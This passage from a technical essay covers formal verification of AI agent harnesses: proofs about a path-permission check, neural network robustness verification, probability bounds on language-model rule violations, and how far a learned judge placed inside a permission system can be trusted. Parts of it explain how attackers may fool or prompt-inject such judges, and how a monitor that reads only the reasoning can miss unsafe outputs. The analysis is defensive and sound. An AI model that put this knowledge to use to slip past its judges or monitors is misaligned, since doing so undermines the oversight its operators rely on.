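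Mondl and colleagues interpret the high figures as better coverage of the policy. But a single rule forbidding all changes would have scored slightly higher. Two of the rules that were triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change, which the recorded agents had apparently not done. The experiment didn't measure whether an agent could still finish its work under these policies. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

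AWS Greenlight requires people to approve rules drafted by a language model before it enforces them, according to Help Net Security. A team chooses the documents and tool-call logs that the model uses, and automated reasoning flags problems such as conflicting rules before people approve the result. The service denies tools and network destinations by default, and it enforces the rules outside the harness, where the agent can't change them. It can later propose new rules based on records of the agent's behavior. That is safe only if the records show acceptable behavior, since a proposal could otherwise turn unwanted behavior into a permission.

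### What a person still has to read

For the finished `allowed`, a reviewer needs to read its contract, the definitions of `Part`, `resolve` and `inside_work`, and the function contracts that Verus accepts without proof. That is a few dozen lines. The reviewer doesn't need to check the loop, its invariant or the solver hints for correctness, because Verus does that.

Proof tools can help people check a specification. Ho and colleagues proved facts about their specifications as well as about the code, for example that decryption reverses encryption. A similar fact for paths is that adding `..` to the end of a path outside `/work` should never bring it inside. This is true of `inside_work` but not of `starts_in_work`, which treats `/work` itself as outside, because that path has only one part, and `/work/..` as inside. Trying to prove this fact would have exposed the bad definition, even if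 nobody had thought of `/work/../etc/passwd`.

Company rules are harder to review because there are so many of them. LoanLogics, an early Greenlight user that sells mortgage-audit technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) explains that a related service, which checks a model's answers against a formal policy, now links each generated rule to its source. A mortgage expert can then compare the rule with the original passage. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says the quality of the results still depends on how well the policy is defined. The links don't show which requirements the model left out, so someone also has to read the source document and look for them.

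## Can a formal specification say what a learned component should do?

A reviewer can check the contract of `allowed` because the rule about `/work` exists apart from the code, but a trained network has no such rule. Developers collect examples and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers fit the examples. According to *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), people use learned models precisely where specifying the target function is effectively impossible. A specification for a pedestrian detector, for instance, would have to cover distance, viewing angle, partly hidden people and the variety of human shapes and poses.

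An agent may contain two learned components: the model that requests actions and, in some harnesses, a second model that judges the requests.

### The right computation and the right function

A network with weights w computes an output f(x) from an input x by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions. The claim that the program running the network computes f correctly is separate from the claim that f is the function its owner wanted.

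Ordinary program verification can address the first claim. The specification is the formula for f, and a proof about a Rust inference library would resemble the SymCrypt proofs, which compare code with a published standard. Rounding is an extra difficulty, because two reasonable programs that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. The meaning of the model file also needs a definition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that ONNX, the standard format for exchanging trained networks in this field, has no formal semantics.

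Proving that an inference library runs a model correctly doesn't help show that the model's decisions are right. If a judge model wrongly approves an upload of private files, a verified library will reproduce the wrong approval exactly.

### Properties that have a formula

Some parts of the second claim can be stated precisely. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) surveys the properties researchers had written down for neural networks. The table gives three of these properties, plus a probability bound, for a network that scores how risky an agent's action is.

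| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x | for all δ with size(δ) ≤ β: f(x + δ) = f(x) | Tiny changes to this request don't change the verdict |
| Precondition and postcondition | for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) | Every transfer above $10,000 gets the verdict "refuse" |
| Monotonicity | for all x₁ ≤ x₂: f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) | Raising the amount never lowers the risk score |
| Probability bound | for x drawn from D: Pr[Q(x, f(x))] ≥ 1 − ε | At most one typical request in 1,000 gets a malformed verdict |

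Local robustness doesn't require f(x) to be correct. If the network wrongly approves x, robustness guarantees that it also wrongly approves everything close to x.

Robustness is too strong a requirement if it must hold for all inputs. If the verdict never changed when an input moved by less than β, the network would have to give every input the same verdict, because any two inputs can be connected by a chain of inputs, each less than β from the next. Seshia and colleagues also give a version that requires only similar outputs for similar inputs, which makes sense for a risk score but not for a yes-or-no verdict.

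Monotonicity relates two runs of the network. A monitor such as Tether observes only the current run, but a verifier with the network's weights can reason about all pairs of inputs at once.

### Proving robustness for a small network

A verifier can't try every δ, so it computes a range for each number inside the network. Take a toy judge that reads two numbers describing an action and produces two scores:

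```
refuse = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
allow  = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
```

The higher score decides the verdict. For x = (3, 1) the scores are 4 and 2, so the verdict is "refuse". Now let each input move by up to 0.4:

```
x₁ in [2.6, 3.4]     x₂ in [0.6, 1.4]
refuse in [3.2, 4.8]     allow in [1.2, 2.8]
```

The lowest possible "refuse" score is higher than the highest possible "allow" score, so the verdict is the same for every input in the box. *Veriphi* (2026) gives the same test for any number of verdicts.

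If the inputs can move by up to 0.6, the ranges become [2.8, 5.2] and [0.8, 3.2]. They overlap, so the test fails, but the verdict still never changes because the difference between the scores is 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. The ranges overlap because the calculation allows x₁ to have different values in the two scores.

The verifier can resolve this by splitting the range of x₁ at 3. In the lower half, "refuse" is at least 2.8 and "allow" is at most 2.6. In the upper half, "refuse" is at least 3.4 and "allow" is at most 3.2. Both halves pass, so the property holds. Real verifiers track more of the dependencies between values than this example does, but the strongest still combine ranges with splitting, and a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

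### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on questions of this kind. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

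Verifiers make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the winner gave one, and Vibecheck gave none. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for each positive answer. Rounding is another source of error, since many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network uses rounded ones. For the competition, the organisers fixed one version of the software that runs the networks and used it to judge every counterexample.

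The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. There were 18 questions about it, some about changing a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. For this reason, the transformer benchmark used two image classifiers that were shallower and narrower than usual, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

Some neural networks have natural specifications. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the aircraft, and verification tools check ten properties that relate ranges of those numbers to the advice. The inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as a set of ranges.

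Text has no such ranges. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated many paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their numbers. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover the larger model, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

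In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified properties of old, small pretrained language models, the versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. One such property is which earlier word a part of the network attends to most. The certificates allow small changes to the numbers that represent each word. These changes are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. The results that cover several layers or the whole network are not proofs, because they rely on an error term estimated by sampling.

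Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard tools must fit all the weights and ranges on one graphics processor, and they adapt methods from model training to spread the work over several. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, but says solvers and range-based methods work only on small networks so far.

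### How often does a language model break a rule?

A language model usually gives a nonzero probability to every possible response, including bad ones, so a specification like "never outputs a private address" is almost always false. It is more useful to ask how probable a violation is, and *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on that probability for a single prompt.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. BEAVER explores the tree of possible responses, always continuing with the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, a fixed test decides whether it satisfies the rule. Suppose the rule is that a response must not contain an address from a private list:

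| What BEAVER has found | Satisfies the rule | Violates it | Undecided | Probability of obeying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| A polite refusal, probability 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | between 0.62 and 1 |
| A listed address, probability 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 | between 0.62 and 0.85 |

The lower bound counts only the responses that passed. The upper bound assumes that every undecided response will pass too. If the owner requires at least 0.9, BEAVER can already report that the prompt is risky, because it would fall short even if all of the remaining 0.23 passed. Sampling can't give this certainty about responses it hasn't drawn.

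Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. On toxic language, Llama-3.3-70B was provably risky on 279 prompts and provably safe on one. Qwen3-4B was provably risky on 54 and safe on 142. Each prompt took about two minutes. Their method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled responses on the same budget.

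These models are far larger than the robustness tools can handle, but the guarantee is narrower. It covers one prompt at a time, responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and one setting for how the model chooses among tokens. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which companies rarely reveal in full for models they offer only as a service. For toxicity, the fixed test was another trained classifier, so the result bounds how often that classifier flags a response as toxic.

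Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to check whether a model's answer follows its written reasoning. When the reasoning contained a secure code draft, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed those cases.

An agent's owner cares about more than one prompt, so some methods draw random prompts or conversations from a whole distribution, count the failures and compute a confidence interval. Moon and Varshney's C³LLM does this for conversations with several turns, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is standard and exact for any sample size. If 20 of 1,000 sampled conversations contain a harmful answer, this method gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2.9%. *Lumos* (2025) shows how to write a specification over a distribution as a program. Its example uses a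 graph of questions that might draw out catastrophic information, with links between questions of similar meaning.

As with random tests of a policy engine, the confidence applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and an attacker who finds one conversation that works can repeat it. A sample with no failures also doesn't show that failures are impossible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interval's lower end is zero in that case.

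Long runs weaken such bounds quickly. If all we know is that each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened before, then 50 turns are all safe with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. After 100 turns, the bound is about 0.37. This matters for agents because one user request can take hundreds of rounds. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens the multi-turn bound by using patterns in how conversations develop.

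### Why "helpful" and "honest" resist

To prove that the agent's summary of `notes.txt` is honest, an owner would need a formula Honest(notes, summary) that is true for exactly the honest summaries. But people disagree about which summaries are honest. If the notes mention a delay and the summary leaves it out, one reader will call the summary misleading and another will call it concise. Whoever writes the formula has to pick an answer, and the proof will then show only that the summary meets that person's definition of honesty.

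Even if everybody agreed, the inputs would be hard to specify. A precondition such as "the user is asking for a summary" has to pick out a set of strings, and nobody has a formal description of all the ways to ask for a summary. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia and colleagues raised the same difficulty for a module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They concluded that a formal specification is very hard, if not impossible, to write for tasks that imitate human perception.

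The program has no access to some other facts. A summary that gives the meeting's date as 14 June may match the notes and still be false if somebody moved the meeting by phone, and no check inside the harness can detect that.

Engineers can sometimes replace a vague property with a check on a record. "The customer wants this refund" can't be written as a formula, but "the shop's database records that the customer confirmed this exact refund" can, and LEANGUARD checks rules of that kind. This works for single consequential actions but wouldn't work for a long report, because the user would have to confirm every sentence.

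Another option is to train the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network as a reference. A proof could then show that the driving network slows down whenever the reference network recognises a stop sign. Regulators could publish such reference networks. The formula is precise, but if the reference network fails to recognise a sign covered in snow, the formula doesn't require the driving network to slow down for it.

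Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. A car's automatic brake has a clear goal, even though its obstacle detector has no clear specification:

```
always:  car is moving  ⇒  distance to nearest obstacle > Δ
```

Proving this still requires an assumption about the detector, because the car won't brake for an obstacle the detector misses. Seshia and colleagues can use the goal to work out where the detector's errors would matter most, but they describe this as guidance for finding failures, not as a specification of the detector.

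The proof about `read_file` avoids this problem because the harness can always refuse to open a file, and refusing never breaks the rule. A rule that requires the agent to act doesn't have this advantage. If an agent must raise an alarm when a server overheats, doing nothing breaks the rule, and the proof would again depend on the model detecting the overheating.

### A judge inside the permission check

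Some harmful actions break no rule that a policy engine can express, which is why Tether's evaluation excluded them. A learned judge might catch some of them, so it makes sense to add one to the permission system. How much of the proof still holds depends on whether the judge can only refuse actions or can also grant them.

Let R(s, a) mean that the fixed rules allow action a when the harness is in state s. Let J be the judge's answer, yes or no, which may depend on anything. If the judge can only refuse, then:

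```
permitted  =  R(s, a) ∧ J
```

Whenever this conjunction is true, so is R(s, a). The argument assumes nothing about J, so it holds even if the judge is careless, broken or controlled by an attacker. It also extends to whole runs. The judge's refusals affect which states a run reaches, but every action that happens satisfies R in the state where it happens. If every action that R allows keeps total spending under its cap, total spending stays under the cap throughout the run.

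In Verus, the judge gets the same treatment as the model, a function with no promises about its result:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn ask_judge(path: &Vec<Part>, context: &String) -> (ok: bool) {
    call_judge_model(path, context)
}

fn permitted(path: &Vec<Part>, context: &String) -> (ok: bool)
    ensures ok ==> inside_work(path@),
{
    allowed(path) && ask_judge(path, context)
}
```

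This postcondition is an implication, while the postcondition of `allowed` was an equality. A judge that refuses everything would satisfy it, so the proof no longer shows that the tool is useful. If a programmer changes `&&` to `||`, Verus rejects the function, since `ask_judge` might return true for `/work/../etc/passwd`.

Owners often want a judge that can grant, because fixed rules refuse too much. Suppose some rules are hard, written H, and the judge may overrule the rest:

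```
permitted  =  H(s, a) ∧ (R(s, a) ∨ J)
```

By the same reasoning, every permitted action satisfies H. This is the strongest guarantee that holds for every judge, because a judge can permit any action that H allows. The rules in R are then only defaults. If there are no hard rules, the judge can permit any action.

If Cedar policies rely on a learned judge's verdict passed in the request, every permit should require `context has judge && context.judge == "safe"`, so that a missing verdict blocks the action. If a policy instead forbids the action when `context.judge == "unsafe"`, the action can go ahead when the judge times out, because Cedar skips that rule when the value is missing.

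A judge that reads secrets can leak them, because each verdict that the agent sees is a yes-or-no answer about what the judge read. A proof that secret data never reaches the model's context requires either that the verdict have the same label as the data or that the judge never read the data.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The fixed rules refuse 60 of the harmful actions and wrongly refuse 100 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Of the refused actions, 35 harmful and 20 legitimate ones break hard rules. The judge misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate ones. Where the judge can overrule rules, the harness consults it only about actions that the rules refuse.

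| Arrangement | Harmful actions allowed | Harmful actions allowed if an attacker always fools the judge | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge alone | 20 | 100 | 99 |
| Judge can only refuse | 8 | 40 | 198 |
| Judge can overrule all but the hard rules | 45 | 65 | 21 |
| Judge can overrule every rule | 52 | 100 | 1 |

When the judge can only refuse, 40 harmful actions get past the rules and the judge misses a fifth of them, so 8 go through. The judge also adds 98 refusals of legitimate work. In the fourth row, the rules still let 40 through, and the judge wrongly grants a fifth of the 25 harmful actions that break only softer rules.

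A proof can guarantee the middle column, which counts the harmful actions that the guaranteed rules fail to exclude. A better judge doesn't change this count. The other two columns depend on measurements of the judge. The first column would probably be worse in practice than in the table, because harmful actions that pass the rules tend to be subtle, and a judge is also more likely to miss those.

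An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Sistla and colleagues note that language-model judges are also vulnerable to prompt injection, so the text that misled the agent may mislead its judge. A harness can limit the number of attempts by stopping the run after a few refusals.

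Statistical methods can give a firmer estimate of the judge's error rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the attacks a judge misses, using known attacks that were not used to write the judge's instructions. If the judge misses 20 of 1,000 such attacks, the bound is the same 2.9% as before. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a similar bound for a model whose output passes through safety filters as it is generated. The judge bound assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the known ones, but attackers have an incentive to try new kinds.

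### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A harness proof covers an agent's actions, but the harms people fear most come from the effects of those actions on the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Seshia and others, proposed extending proofs to those effects. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

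Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so they can guarantee facts about a model of the world but not about the world itself. The model can be close enough for a few mechanical parts, but for the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, it would have to describe human bodies and societies in detail that nobody can compute or measure. Dickson also doubted that progress in AI would remove these obstacles in time.

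Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to its model, but they disagree about how good a model one can build for the cases that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of the objection by letting the world model include uncertainty. The model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. Moon and Varshney's proof takes this to an extreme for the AI, allowing it to do anything its action type permits.

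This answer is harder to apply when safety depends on how people behave. Suppose an agent sends emails, and the specification is that no reader comes to harm by acting on one. A world model that lets readers do anything certainly includes whatever real readers will do, but under it any email might lead to harm, so the only provably safe agent sends none. To prove that a useful agent is safe, people would have to exclude some reactions from the model and justify each exclusion with evidence about human behaviour. For `read_file`, the world model contains only a disk and a kernel's guarantee about `openat2`, which engineers can test directly.

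In 2026, Moon and Varshney cited a bottleneck that Dalrymple and colleagues had identified, the labour of writing specifications and proofs by hand. Their AI pipeline produced both for PocketFlow, and AI agents have since written proofs about thousands of lines of production Rust. Progress in AI has therefore reduced the labour of proving things about code sooner than a sceptic in 2024 might have expected. But Moon and Varshney verified nothing beyond the harness, so they needed no model of people, markets or biology. Their result is evidence for proofs about software that confines an agent, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection, which concerns what happens after an action takes effect in the world.
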